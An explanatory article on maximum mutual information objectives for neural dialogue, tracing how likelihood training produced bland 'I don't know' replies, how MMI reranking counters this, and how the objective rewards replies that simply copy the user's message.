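# Maximum mutual information objectives for dialogue and the copying shortcut

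## Why likelihood-trained chatbots gave bland replies

Maximum mutual information (MMI) is an objective for dialogue systems. It scores a reply by how closely it depends on the message it answers, which information theory measures as mutual information. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced MMI to neural dialogue systems in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to stop chatbots from answering so many messages with "I don't know". MMI has a weakness called the copying shortcut, in which a reply repeats the user's words and so depends very closely on the message without answering it.

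The chatbots discussed here date from the second half of the 2010s. Developers now train a large language model on a vast body of text, then adjust it with example conversations and with reinforcement learning on human preferences and checkable tasks. The older systems were much smaller and learned only from pairs of messages and replies, so the cause of their blandness is fairly easy to trace.

### How the model scored and chose a reply

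Most of these chatbots were sequence-to-sequence models, a type of neural network first developed for machine translation. Such a network takes in one string of tokens (words or punctuation marks) and produces another. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) applied the design to conversation with hardly any change. They trained one network on IT helpdesk chats and another on 62 million sentences from film subtitles, with each line treated as a message and the next as its reply.

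Write S for the message and T for the reply, made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the last of which marks the end. The network never scores a reply in one step. It gives a probability for each token in turn, given the message and the tokens already in place, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the score of the whole:

log p(T|S) = log p(t₁|S) + log p(t₂|S, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ|S, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

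A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and a score closer to zero means a more likely reply. A model that computes p(T|S) is called a forward model. During training, it receives a real message and the reply a person gave, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to raise the log-probability of that reply. Over millions of pairs, this moves the model's probabilities closer to how often people give each reply.

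In use, the system has no human reply to follow, so it needs a search procedure. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and feeds it back in as context for the next. Beam search with a beam of size K keeps K unfinished replies at once. At each step, it extends each reply by its K most probable next tokens, which gives K × K candidates, and keeps the best K. Replies that reach the end marker go onto a list of finished candidates, and the system answers with the highest-ranked one. Li and colleagues used a beam of size 200.

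Vinyals and Le conceded in their abstract that the model was "optimizing the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information over many turns, but the model was trained only to predict the next one. They also found its answers short and sometimes unsatisfying.

### Why "I don't know" came out on top

Li and colleagues published some of the lists of replies that beam search produced from a model trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. The stock replies below topped their lists. The researchers picked the specific replies by hand, mostly from much further down.

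| Message | Stock reply | Score | Specific reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | −0.86 | I'm going home. | −1.09 |

The scores are log-probabilities averaged per token, so short and long replies can be compared. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, −0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.40 per token and −1.55 to about 0.21. Over five tokens, this difference makes the stock reply roughly 25 times as probable as "My name is Robert."

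Part of the reason is that people say "I don't know" a lot, but the larger part is that specific answers divide the probability among many different strings. Suppose that 95 of every 100 characters who hear the question give their names, all of them different, and the other five say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of 1 per cent and "I don't know" has 5 per cent, so it is the likeliest single string even though most characters gave a name. Differences of wording divide the probability further: "My name is John" (−1.58) and "My name's John" (−1.59) are separate entries on the same list. Jiwei Li, the first author of the 2015 paper, later made the point in a Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), that dull replies are much alike while specific replies differ from one another.

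Always choosing the most probable reply then makes a reply with only a small lead dominate the output, because the system gives it every time it ranks first. A system that sampled replies according to their probabilities would say "I don't know" about as often as people do. In the subtitle data that Li and colleagues used, 0.45 per cent of sentences contained "I don't know". Four strings made up 32 per cent of the trained model's replies: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", and a sentence doubting that something is a good idea. Two of these strings lack the phrase "I don't know", so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap.

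If this account is right, a more thorough search should make the output blander, and there is some evidence that it did. Li and colleagues measured diversity on Twitter conversations by dividing the number of different two-word sequences in the output by the number of words generated. Greedy search, which often misses the most probable reply, scored 0.148, and the beam of 200 scored 0.107. The greedy replies were also slightly closer to the ones people had written. The researchers considered random sampling as a remedy but preferred to look for a better objective rather than "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it".

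### Many good replies to one message

Machine translation used the same networks and search but didn't produce a German or French counterpart of "I don't know". Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, illustrate the difference with the remark "I would add Metropolis to the list." Their sample replies praise the film, praise its director or ask whether it comes from a book, but their two French translations of the remark are nearly identical.

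They also give a mathematical argument that splits the log-probability of a reply into two terms, one for selecting its words given the message and one for ordering them. When a message has K different correct replies, the maximum of the first term falls roughly as log(1/K), so messages with many good answers are harder to learn. The message has almost no effect on the second term unless the reply is a stock phrase, and training mostly teaches which word orders are common in general. Both effects favour replies built from frequent words. The derivation assumes that a reply's words are independent of one another and that word frequencies follow an idealised distribution, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

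Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested the idea on 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. They shuffled a portion of the German side, so that an English sentence no longer had one predictable German counterpart, and kept everything else fixed. With the pairs intact, the translations were 98.9 per cent as long as the human ones. With half the pairs shuffled the figure was 96.6 per cent, with three quarters 92.6 per cent, and with all of them 74.0 per cent. As more pairs were shuffled, the translations also used a smaller vocabulary and a larger share of common words. A dialogue model with the same architecture, trained on film scripts, produced replies 81.3 per cent as long as the human ones.

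So a weak link between input and output is enough to produce short, common sentences in a system that otherwise translates well. The experiment is less direct evidence about conversation, because a shuffled German sentence is a wrong translation of the English sentence it is paired with, whereas many different replies may suit the same message. Much of the effect also appears only at the last step, when the English sentence carries no information about the German one. Wei and colleagues claim only to have found one possible cause.

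### Entropy, mutual information and the backward model

Information theory has a measure for how widely probability spreads over a set of possibilities. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the values that X can take. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, applied the measure to both messages and replies. "What did you do today?" has high entropy because many different replies follow it, while "What color is the sky?" has low entropy. As a reply, "I don't know" has high entropy because it follows a wide range of messages. They removed the pairs with the highest entropy from a collection of everyday English dialogues, up to 14.3 per cent of the data when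 they filtered by both message and reply, and reported more varied output from models trained on the remainder. That supports the account above, though they relied on automatic measures and left extensive human evaluation for later. Their entropy estimates are also rough, because 60,000 of the 72,000 distinct messages in the collection occurred with only one reply and so had an entropy of zero, however open-ended they were.

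Mutual information compares two entropies. It is the uncertainty about the message before one sees the reply, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the message reveals about the reply. It is an average over all messages and replies. For a single pair, the pointwise mutual information, log p(T|S) − log p(T), compares the probability of the reply T after the message S with its probability in general. It is positive when the message makes the reply more likely, zero when the message makes no difference, and negative when the message makes the reply less likely.

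A small invented case shows how this differs from plain likelihood. Users send "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" equally often. Either question draws "I don't know" with probability 0.6; otherwise the first draws "My name is John" and the second "Twenty-five", each with probability 0.4. For the question about the name, the pointwise values are:

- "I don't know": log₂(0.6 / 0.6) = 0 bits
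- "My name is John": log₂(0.4 / 0.2) = 1 bit

The name's overall probability is 0.2 because only half the messages ask for a name. When a message does ask for one, "I don't know" has the higher likelihood, 0.6 to 0.4, but the name has the higher pointwise mutual information. Averaged over all exchanges, the mutual information is 0.4 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to tell the two questions apart.

By Bayes' theorem, pointwise mutual information also equals log p(S|T) − log p(S). The first term is the log probability of the message given the reply. A model that estimates this probability is called a backward model, and its output is the backward likelihood. Li and colleagues built theirs by training the same kind of network again with messages and replies swapped. In the invented example, a backward model gives the question about the name a probability of 1 when it receives "My name is John",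 but at most 0.5 when it receives "I don't know". Because p(S) is fixed for any one message, the backward likelihood alone ranks candidate replies in the same order as pointwise mutual information.

The objective is older than neural chatbots. Li and colleagues took it from speech recognition, where Bahl, Brown and colleagues introduced it in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition* (1986). *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) describes the method as maximising the mutual information between a recorded sound and its correct transcription, averaged over the training set. A transcriber has already provided the correct answer, and training strengthens its connection to the sound, whereas a chatbot that uses mutual information to choose among its own candidate replies has no such fixed answer.

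### Varied wording and informative replies

Researchers often described the trouble with these chatbots as a lack of diversity, a term that covers two faults. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) distinguished them in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*. A chatbot that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" varies its wording but tells the user nothing. For the opposite fault, they imagine a chatbot that always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz", which they class as informative but not diverse. That example fits their own definition badly. They measure informativeness by mutual information, and "I like music" carries some only if the chatbot keeps it for messages about hobbies or taste. If the chatbot gives that reply to every message, it carries no mutual information, just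 as "I don't know" would carry none.

The distinction matters in practice because variety is much easier to count. The score that Li and colleagues used for Twitter, the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number of words, rises when a system learns a new way to say that it does not know. When they combined MMI with an older technique that favours candidates unlike one another, the wording became more varied, but the meanings did not, and performance did not improve.

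## The mutual-information objective and how replies are reranked with it

### Two forms of one objective

Li and colleagues started from the pointwise mutual information of a message S and a reply T, written with their joint probability:

log [ p(S,T) / (p(S) p(T)) ]

Since p(S,T) equals p(S) p(T|S), the factor p(S) cancels, which leaves

log p(T|S) − log p(T)

The subtraction costs "I don't know" far more than "My name is Robert". A weight, lambda (λ), sets how strongly the second term counts:

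log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

Li and colleagues called this form MMI-antiLM because it subtracts a term computed by a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is without considering any message.

The other form follows from Bayes' theorem. In logarithms, the theorem gives

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Putting the right-hand side in place of log p(T) turns the weighted score into

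log p(T|S) − λ [log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)]

and collecting the terms gives

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

Since p(S) is fixed for any one message, the last term drops out, which leaves MMI-bidi, short for bidirectional:

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

When λ is 0, both forms reduce to plain likelihood. When λ is 1, MMI-antiLM equals the pointwise mutual information, and MMI-bidi reduces to the backward likelihood.

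The invented exchange about names and ages shows the two forms at work. For replies to "What is your name?", the scores in bits are:

| λ | Reply | MMI-antiLM | MMI-bidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I don't know | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0 | My name is John | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| 0.5 | I don't know | −0.37 | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | My name is John | −0.16 | −0.66 |
| 1 | I don't know | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | My name is John | 1 | 0 |

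For any λ, the two columns differ by the same amount for both replies, so they rank the replies the same way. The name ranks above "I don't know" once λ exceeds about 0.37.

### Separately trained models

The two forms agree because every probability in the example comes from one joint distribution. Real systems estimate the probabilities with separate networks: a forward model, a backward model and, for MMI-antiLM, a language model. Each network has its own weights and errors, and training does not force the networks' outputs to satisfy Bayes' theorem.

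Xia, Qin and colleagues measured the mismatch in machine translation in *Dual Supervised Learning* (2017). The log-probability of a sentence pair can be computed as log p(x) + log p(y|x) or as log p(y) + log p(x|y), and the two results should be equal. For English and French models trained separately, the squared difference on the test set was 1,545.68. If that figure is an average over sentence pairs, the two results typically differed by about 39, a very large gap on a logarithmic scale. Training both models together with a penalty on the difference improved English-to-French translation but reduced the squared difference only to 1,468.28. Some of the gap must come from the language models that supplied p(x) and p(y), which stayed fixed during the joint training. A mismatch changes a ranking only if it varies between candidates for the same message, and the published figure doesn't measure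 how often that happens. Still, with errors this large there is little reason to expect MMI-antiLM and MMI-bidi to choose the same replies.

Li and colleagues trained every model by maximum likelihood, as usual, and used MMI only when the system chose a reply. They considered it difficult to train sequence-to-sequence models on mutual information, and they wanted to adjust λ without retraining.

### Why MMI-antiLM produced ungrammatical text

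Both terms of MMI-antiLM break down into one number per token, so beam search can apply the score while it builds a reply. However, a general language model gives a high probability to fluent sentences as well as to stock phrases, so subtracting log p(T) penalises both.

In theory a λ below 1 prevents any harm. The score is equal to

[log p(T|S) − log p(T)] + (1 − λ) log p(T)

and the second part still favours text that is probable in general. This protection depends on accurate probabilities, however. Suppose that the forward model gives a garbled string a log-probability of −12 and the language model gives it −30, while a fluent reply gets −8 and −10. With λ at 0.5, the garbled string scores −12 + 15 = 3 and the fluent reply −8 + 5 = −3. Under a single joint distribution, the garbled string could have these values only if the message really made it about 66 million times more likely. Two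 networks trained apart can arrive at them by mistake, and a search through many thousands of strings is likely to find such mistakes. Li and colleagues did find that the system tended to select ungrammatical replies that the forward model had failed to penalise.

Their remedy was to subtract the language-model term for only the first few words. They replaced log p(T) with

log U(T) = Σ g(k) log p(tₖ|t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

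where g(k) is 1 up to a chosen position and 0 after it. (The paper prints g(k) as a factor on the probabilities themselves, but a single zero would then wipe out the whole product, so the weights have to apply to the logarithms.) The researchers gave two reasons for the cut-off. The first words largely determine how a sentence continues, so a penalty there does the most for variety. The message also loses influence as the reply grows, and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late in long sentences. A gradual decline in g(k) worked no better than a sharp one.

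With the cut-off, the score penalises stock openings but not clichés later in the reply. Even with perfect probabilities, this version would therefore no longer rank replies in the same order as MMI-bidi.

### Generating a list and reranking it

MMI-bidi faces a different obstacle. The backward model needs a complete reply before it can compute the probability of the message, so it can't guide an ordinary search word by word. Scoring every complete reply is out of the question, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, the maximum length that Li and colleagues set. They used an approximation in three steps:

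1. Beam search with a beam of 200 generates a list of complete candidates using the forward model alone. The list grows much longer than 200, because finished candidates make room in the beam for others.
2. The backward model computes log p(S|T) for each candidate.
3. The system combines the forward score, the backward score and a term for length, and answers with the candidate that has the highest total.

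Other groups adopted the recipe. Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2018), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, used it in a chatbot that drew on customers' comments about restaurants and other businesses, and wrote out the reranking score. Leaving aside the comments, which their forward model also received as input, it is

log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) + γ|T|

where |T| is the number of words in the reply and γ is a second weight. The forward term now has a weight of 1 instead of 1 − λ. Only the ratio between the two weights affects the ranking, so a λ of 1 in this formula corresponds to 0.5 in the original one. The length term is there because every extra word lowers log p(T|S), which gives short replies an advantage.

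Both groups set the two weights with minimum error rate training, a method from machine translation that searches for the weights with the best BLEU score on development conversations. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in replies written by people. Li and colleagues report that tuning on BLEU tended to give the forward and backward models roughly equal weight.

Ghazvininejad and colleagues noted that their own models often didn't need the backward term. They kept it in every system because the ordinary sequence-to-sequence model they compared against gave commonplace replies without it. This suggests that replies were bland partly because the ordinary model lacked specific information to draw on, which choosing replies better cannot provide.

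Li and colleagues acknowledged two limitations of this approximation. The forward model generates the candidates, so the reply with the best MMI score may never be among them. The backward model can help only if the candidates differ in substance.

### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

The larger experiment used 23 million Twitter conversations from the summer of 2012 for training and 2,114 for testing. Each test message had several reference replies. The test set's compilers had favoured relevant and interesting replies, so a dull answer was likely to score badly. The table compares MMI with plain likelihood and with two older systems based on phrase-by-phrase machine translation, which had about 50 million training examples. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 are Li and colleagues' diversity scores for single words and two-word sequences.

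| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Phrase-based translation, neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |

MMI-bidi raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270, so its output was more varied and also closer to what people had written. The BLEU gain is more informative, since the translation-based systems had even more varied wording but lower BLEU than MMI-bidi. The backward likelihood may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also tuned the MMI systems on BLEU and gave them a length term, while the baseline used likelihood alone. Cutting the beam from 200 to 20 lowered BLEU for MMI-bidi only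 slightly, from 5.90 to 5.76. These two figures don't match the 5.22 in the main results, so only the difference between them is useful.

In one sample, a Twitter user asked how long it took to learn a drill. The baseline answered "I don't even know" and MMI-bidi answered "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is more specific but gives a date instead of a duration. In another, both systems replied "What time you going?" to "I am off all week next week", so reranking left an odd answer in place.

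For film dialogue, Li and colleagues trained on subtitles and tested on 2,000 pairs of lines from scripts that name the speakers. BLEU was 1.28 for plain likelihood, 1.74 for MMI-antiLM and 1.44 for MMI-bidi. Distinct-2 was 0.0136, 0.066 and 0.0303 in the same order. The paper gives the BLEU gain for MMI-bidi as 28.2 per cent, but a rise from 1.28 to 1.44 is 12.5 per cent. The BLEU scores are all low partly because each message had only one reference reply.

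Here MMI-antiLM did better than MMI-bidi, the reverse of the Twitter result. Li and colleagues attributed this to the forward model's candidate replies, which were very conservative on this data. Reranking can't help when most of the candidates are variations on "I don't know", whereas MMI-antiLM acts during the search and can steer it away from stock openings. When the message was "How much time do you have here?", the baseline replied "I don't know" and MMI-antiLM replied "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." MMI-antiLM answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", which avoids the stock phrase but has little to do with the message.

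Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare replies to 1,000 of the Twitter test messages. Five judges compared each pair of replies and could declare a tie. MMI-bidi had a mean advantage of 0.11 over the likelihood baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), where zero means no preference. Its advantage was 0.08 over greedy search and 0.28 to 0.29 over the two translation-based systems, even though those systems used more varied wording.

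The judges in these comparisons were told to prefer replies that were more specific to the conversation over generic ones. Their choices therefore confirm that MMI made the replies more specific, which was its purpose, but the judges might have chosen differently if asked simply which reply was better. Separately, seven judges per reply rated the overall quality of MMI-bidi's output on a five-point scale, without the instruction about specificity. The average was 3.84. No other system was rated this way, so the score shows that the replies were acceptable but not whether MMI had improved them.

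### Using the backward model during the search

The film results suggested that reranking came too late. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, trained an additional model to estimate the backward likelihood of a finished reply while it was still incomplete, and added the estimate to the score at every step of the beam search. On film dialogue, BLEU was 1.45 for ordinary beam search, 1.72 for reranking and 1.87 for the new method. Most of the improvement over reranking came from longer replies, where BLEU rose from 1.34 to 1.52, compared with 2.10 to 2.13 for short replies. The researchers explained that as a search gets longer, more of the candidates share the same few openings, until they differ only in punctuation or minor word endings.

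Putting more weight on the backward estimate carried a risk. The system answered the line "it's an 8 symbol address" by saying it didn't know the exact address when the weight was 1, but with "it's a very old house in paris" when the weight was 5.

Han, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation*, used a network that predicts all the words of a reply independently. They replaced the backward likelihood of the whole reply with an average over its individual words, so that the system could score each word as soon as it produced it. The system then chose among the resulting candidates with an ordinary forward and backward model. Judges found 52.9 per cent of its replies coherent with the message, compared with 46.8 per cent for reranking and 41.9 per cent for plain likelihood. The average is a rough substitute for p(S|T) because it ignores whatever the words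 convey only in combination.

### DialoGPT: sampled candidates and the backward likelihood alone

Sampling the candidates also gives a more varied list. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this with a much larger model in *DIALOGPT*. They started from GPT-2, OpenAI's general-purpose language model at the time, and trained it further on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. For each message, a version with 345 million parameters generated 16 candidates by top-K sampling, which picks each token at random from the K most probable ones (here, K = 10). A backward model of the same size then computed the probability of the message given each candidate, and the system returned the candidate with the highest probability.

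This is MMI-bidi with λ set to 1, applied to a short list of 16 candidates. The reranking uses neither the forward model's scores nor a length term. The forward model still protects the quality of the output, because it generates all the candidates. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model itself to maximise the backward likelihood, it ended up repeating the user's message.

They tested the reranked system on 6,000 Reddit messages with several reference replies each. The BLEU scores below are based on sequences of up to four words, and the first two columns are percentages.

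| Replies from | BLEU | distinct-2 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, greedy search | 4.56 | 26.3 | 12.19 |
| Model alone, beam search | 7.92 | 48.74 | 11.34 |
| 16 samples, reranked | 3.94 | 45.55 | 17.21 |
| People | 7.48 | 63.0 | 13.10 |

Compared with greedy search, reranking raised distinct-2 from 26.3 to 45.55 per cent and lowered BLEU from 4.56 to 3.94. Some of the added variety probably comes from the sampling, which produces more varied text than always choosing the most likely token. A fair test would compare the reranked replies with samples picked at random from the same lists, but Zhang and colleagues did not report this comparison.

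The replies also grew to an average of 17.21 words, about four more than people wrote. Sampling may again account for part of this, but the backward likelihood also favors longer replies, because each added detail can help identify the message and nothing in the score penalizes extra words.

Human judges preferred the reranked replies despite their lower BLEU. For 2,000 test messages, Zhang and colleagues showed each pair of replies to three judges. The judges chose the reranked reply as more relevant and appropriate to the preceding turn in 52 per cent of cases and the reply from the model alone in 40 per cent, with no preference in the rest. For informativeness and for sounding human, the split was 54 to 41 per cent. These results are stronger evidence for MMI than the earlier comparisons on Twitter, because the judges assessed relevance separately and weren't asked to mark down generic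 replies.

Judges even slightly preferred the reranked replies to those written by people, by 48 to 43 per cent for relevance and 50 to 46 per cent for the other two questions. Zhang and colleagues had not expected this. They suggested that many of the real Reddit comments were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges didn't know, in which case the result would depend as much on the Reddit comments as on the chatbot.

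The fall in BLEU is weak evidence against reranking, because BLEU also failed to match the judges' preferences in another comparison. Beam search had the highest BLEU in the table, above even the human replies, but judges preferred greedy search on all three questions.

### Reranking answers from large language models

Researchers have since used the same scores in systems that answer questions and solve problems. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) generated 16 answers to each question with Google's Gemini Pro 1.0. Like Zhang and colleagues, they kept the answer with the highest backward likelihood. Their backward model had learned to predict each token from the ones that follow it.

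They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 questions on which GPT-4 judges each answer against one from a reference model. The win rates are corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, since otherwise a gain could come from length alone. A single answer from Gemini won 24.4 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer most likely under Gemini itself raised this to 27.1 per cent, and choosing by backward likelihood raised it to 32.4 per cent. Choosing with a model trained in the normal direction and only prompted to score the question gave 29.2 per cent.

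*LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the full MMI-bidi score, with its forward term and λ, to choose among 64 solutions to mathematics problems. The paper also derived the score's equivalence to MMI-antiLM in the same way as Li and colleagues ten years earlier. It compared reranking with a random choice from the same 64 samples, the control missing from DialoGPT. For the model QwenMath on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, a random choice was right 73.9 per cent of the time, greedy search 78.0 per cent and the reranked choice 80.8 per cent. On the harder AIME 2024, the figures were 11.3, 16.7 and 23.3 per cent, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the lead over greedy search is two problems. The paper did not compare its method with verifiers trained to recognise correct solutions.

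They attribute the gain to the fact that faulty solutions often leave out part of the problem. In one example, a download has to restart partway through, and the forward model's top-ranked solution ignored the restart. The backward model scored this solution lower because the restart is harder to reconstruct from a solution that never mentions it.

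## What mutual information rewards: replies that identify the message

A backward model scores a solution higher if it makes the problem easier to reconstruct, whether the solution mentions every part of the problem or simply restates it. In dialogue, this favours replies that repeat the user's words. *Learning from Perturbations* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2021) gives an example in which the message was "What have you done with him in the bar last night?" A model trained on likelihood answered "Nothing at all." After reranking with MMI, the top reply was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night." Both replies give the user the same answer, but nine of the eleven words in the longer one come from the question.

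### Two meanings of "informative"

A generic reply scores badly because the message is hard to guess from it, as Li and colleagues noted. But making the message easier to guess doesn't necessarily make a reply more useful, because the user already knows the message.

An "informative" reply can be one that shows which message it answers, or one that tells the user something new. Mutual information measures only how well a reply identifies the message, but Zhang and colleagues, in their 2018 work on informative and diverse replies, used it to find replies that "fully address the input query".

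A reply can tell a customer what they wanted to know and still have no mutual information with their message. Suppose half of a shop's customers ask "Are you open?" and the other half ask "Are you closed?" The shop is open half the time, whichever question is asked, and its chatbot truthfully answers "Yes" or "No". Each customer learns what they wanted to know, which is one bit. But "Yes" is the right answer to each question half the time, so the reply alone gives no clue to which question was asked, and the mutual information between message and reply is zero. A chatbot that repeated the question back would tell customers nothing but would score one bit, the maximum here.

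Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call this kind of dependence synergy. The question and the reply together reveal whether the shop is open, although neither gives any information about it alone. A measure of what the customer learns therefore has to treat the question as known. If F is the fact the customer wants, the right measure is I(F;T|S), the conditional mutual information between the fact and the reply given the message. It is one bit for the truthful chatbot and zero for the one that echoes.

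Most real replies partly identify the message and partly answer it. "My name is John" answers a question and suggests what the question was. Short replies of agreement are closer to the shop's "Yes". *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), on group learning with AI, notes that a phrase such as "yeah, that sounds great" can show that a speaker has accepted an idea while sharing little of its content. The paper therefore scores endorsement separately from similarity of meaning. MMI would give the same phrase a low score because the phrase fits many messages.

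### The upper limit and the copy that reaches it

The definition of mutual information sets a limit on what any reply can earn:

I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T) ≤ H(S)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty, H(S|T), cannot be negative. When the reply is the message itself, no uncertainty remains and I(S;S) = H(S). Williams and Beer state the general property that self-information maximises mutual information. A chatbot that repeats every message therefore gets the highest possible score.

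Any reply that lets a reader work out the exact message also reaches the limit, including the message spelled backwards or the message followed by a full and correct answer. Adding an answer to a copy therefore doesn't change its score. The objective doesn't require copying, but copying is an easy way to satisfy it because the system doesn't need to know the answer.

The entropy of the replies shows where new content goes:

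H(T) = I(S;T) + H(T|S)

The last term measures the variation in replies that the message does not determine. This variation includes facts that the system supplies, such as a train's departure time, and random noise. The term does not appear in H(S) − H(S|T), so increasing it does not by itself increase mutual information.

Suppose a chatbot plays one of 1,024 characters, picked at random for each exchange, and every character has a different name and telephone number. Half of the users ask for the name and half for the number. Truthful replies have 11 bits of entropy, one for which question the user asked and ten for which character is speaking. Their mutual information with the message is one bit. An echo of the question also scores one bit, so the ten bits the user wanted add nothing to the score. If the truthful chatbot says "I don't know" to a tenth of all questions, its score falls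 to 0.9 bits, which is lower than the echo's.

For a single message and reply, the limit follows from the backward form of pointwise mutual information:

log p(S|T) − log p(S) ≤ −log p(S)

The right-hand side is larger for rarer messages. If one message in a million has exactly the user's wording, a reply that identifies it receives a reward of about 20 bits. The reward for copying is therefore largest for long and unusual messages, even though these messages often need a careful answer.

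### A bland reply, an answer and a near-copy

MMI systems usually combine this reward with plain likelihood, and any of several replies can score highest depending on how the two are weighted. The invented probabilities below show how the choice works for the question about the bar.

| Reply | Probability after this question | Probability in general |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 0.05 | 0.01 |
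| Nothing at all. | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| I have done nothing with him in the bar last night. | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

The near-copy has two values because the result depends on how often people echo a question in this way. The MMI-antiLM score is log p(T|S) − λ log p(T). With logarithms to base 10, which rank the replies in the same order as any other base, the scores are:

- "I don't know": −1.30 + 2λ
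- "Nothing at all": −2 + 4λ
- near-copy, if people echo with probability 10⁻⁵: −5 + 9λ
- near-copy, if people echo with probability 10⁻³: −3 + 9λ

Raising λ helps rare strings most, so the near-copy gains more than twice as fast as the short answer. At three settings the scores are:

| λ | I don't know | Nothing at all | Near-copy, echoes at 10⁻⁵ | Near-copy, echoes at 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
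| 0 | −1.30 | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

If people echo with probability 10⁻⁵, "I don't know" scores highest while λ is below about 0.35, the short answer scores highest from there to 0.60, and the near-copy scores highest above 0.60. If they echo with probability 10⁻³, the near-copy overtakes "I don't know" at about 0.24, where it already scores above the short answer, so the short answer never scores highest. Increasing λ then takes the system directly from a bland reply to a copied one.

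Once the echo probability exceeds about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, or one reply in 5,600, the short answer doesn't score highest at any value of λ. At λ = 1, the setting Zhang and colleagues used to rerank DialoGPT's candidates, the answer would outscore the near-copy only if people echoed the message in fewer than one in ten million replies.

Zhang and colleagues (2018) criticised Li and colleagues for choosing λ by hand between 0 and 1, because such a score "deviates from the actual MI objective". It does deviate, but in this example the short answer can win only because of that deviation. The exact objective, with λ at 1, selects the near-copy at both echo rates.

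### When a reply can win

The same comparison works for any list of candidates. A reply T beats a rival R that is rarer in general when

λ < [log p(T|S) − log p(R|S)] / [log p(T) − log p(R)]

and it beats a rival Q that is more common in general when

λ > [log p(Q|S) − log p(T|S)] / [log p(Q) − log p(T)]

For T to beat a rival with the same general probability, the rival must be less probable than T given the message. T beats every rival if a single λ between 0 and 1 satisfies the conditions for all of them.

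Each ratio is the log-likelihood lost per unit of rarity gained. Moving from "I don't know" to "Nothing at all" loses 0.70 units of log-likelihood and gains two units of rarity, a ratio of 0.35. When echoes have probability 10⁻⁵, moving from the answer to the near-copy loses three units and gains five, a ratio of 0.60. The answer can win because the first ratio is lower than the second. When echoes have probability 10⁻³, the second ratio falls to 0.20 and the answer can no longer win.

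On a graph of log-likelihood against rarity, the replies that can win lie along the upper edge of the set of candidates. A good answer that falls below the straight line between a bland reply and a copy can't win, whatever the value of λ. Even when some range of λ would select the good answer, that range differs from message to message, and these systems normally use one λ for all messages.

### Errors in the objective and errors in the model

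The example treats the probabilities as exact, so the near-copy wins because it does identify the message. A learned backward model can also get these probabilities wrong. Suppose that people mostly say "We were in the bar last night" after "Where were you?" If the model links replies to messages with the same words, it may give too much probability to questions that mention a bar and last night. When replies to such a question are reranked, one with those words would then score too high.

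Language models can exploit repeated text. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, each two to four times in a row, and had them guess the next word at intervals. GPT-2 predicted the text almost perfectly after one presentation, while people improved only modestly. For one passage, the correlation between GPT-2's accuracy and people's accuracy across words fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

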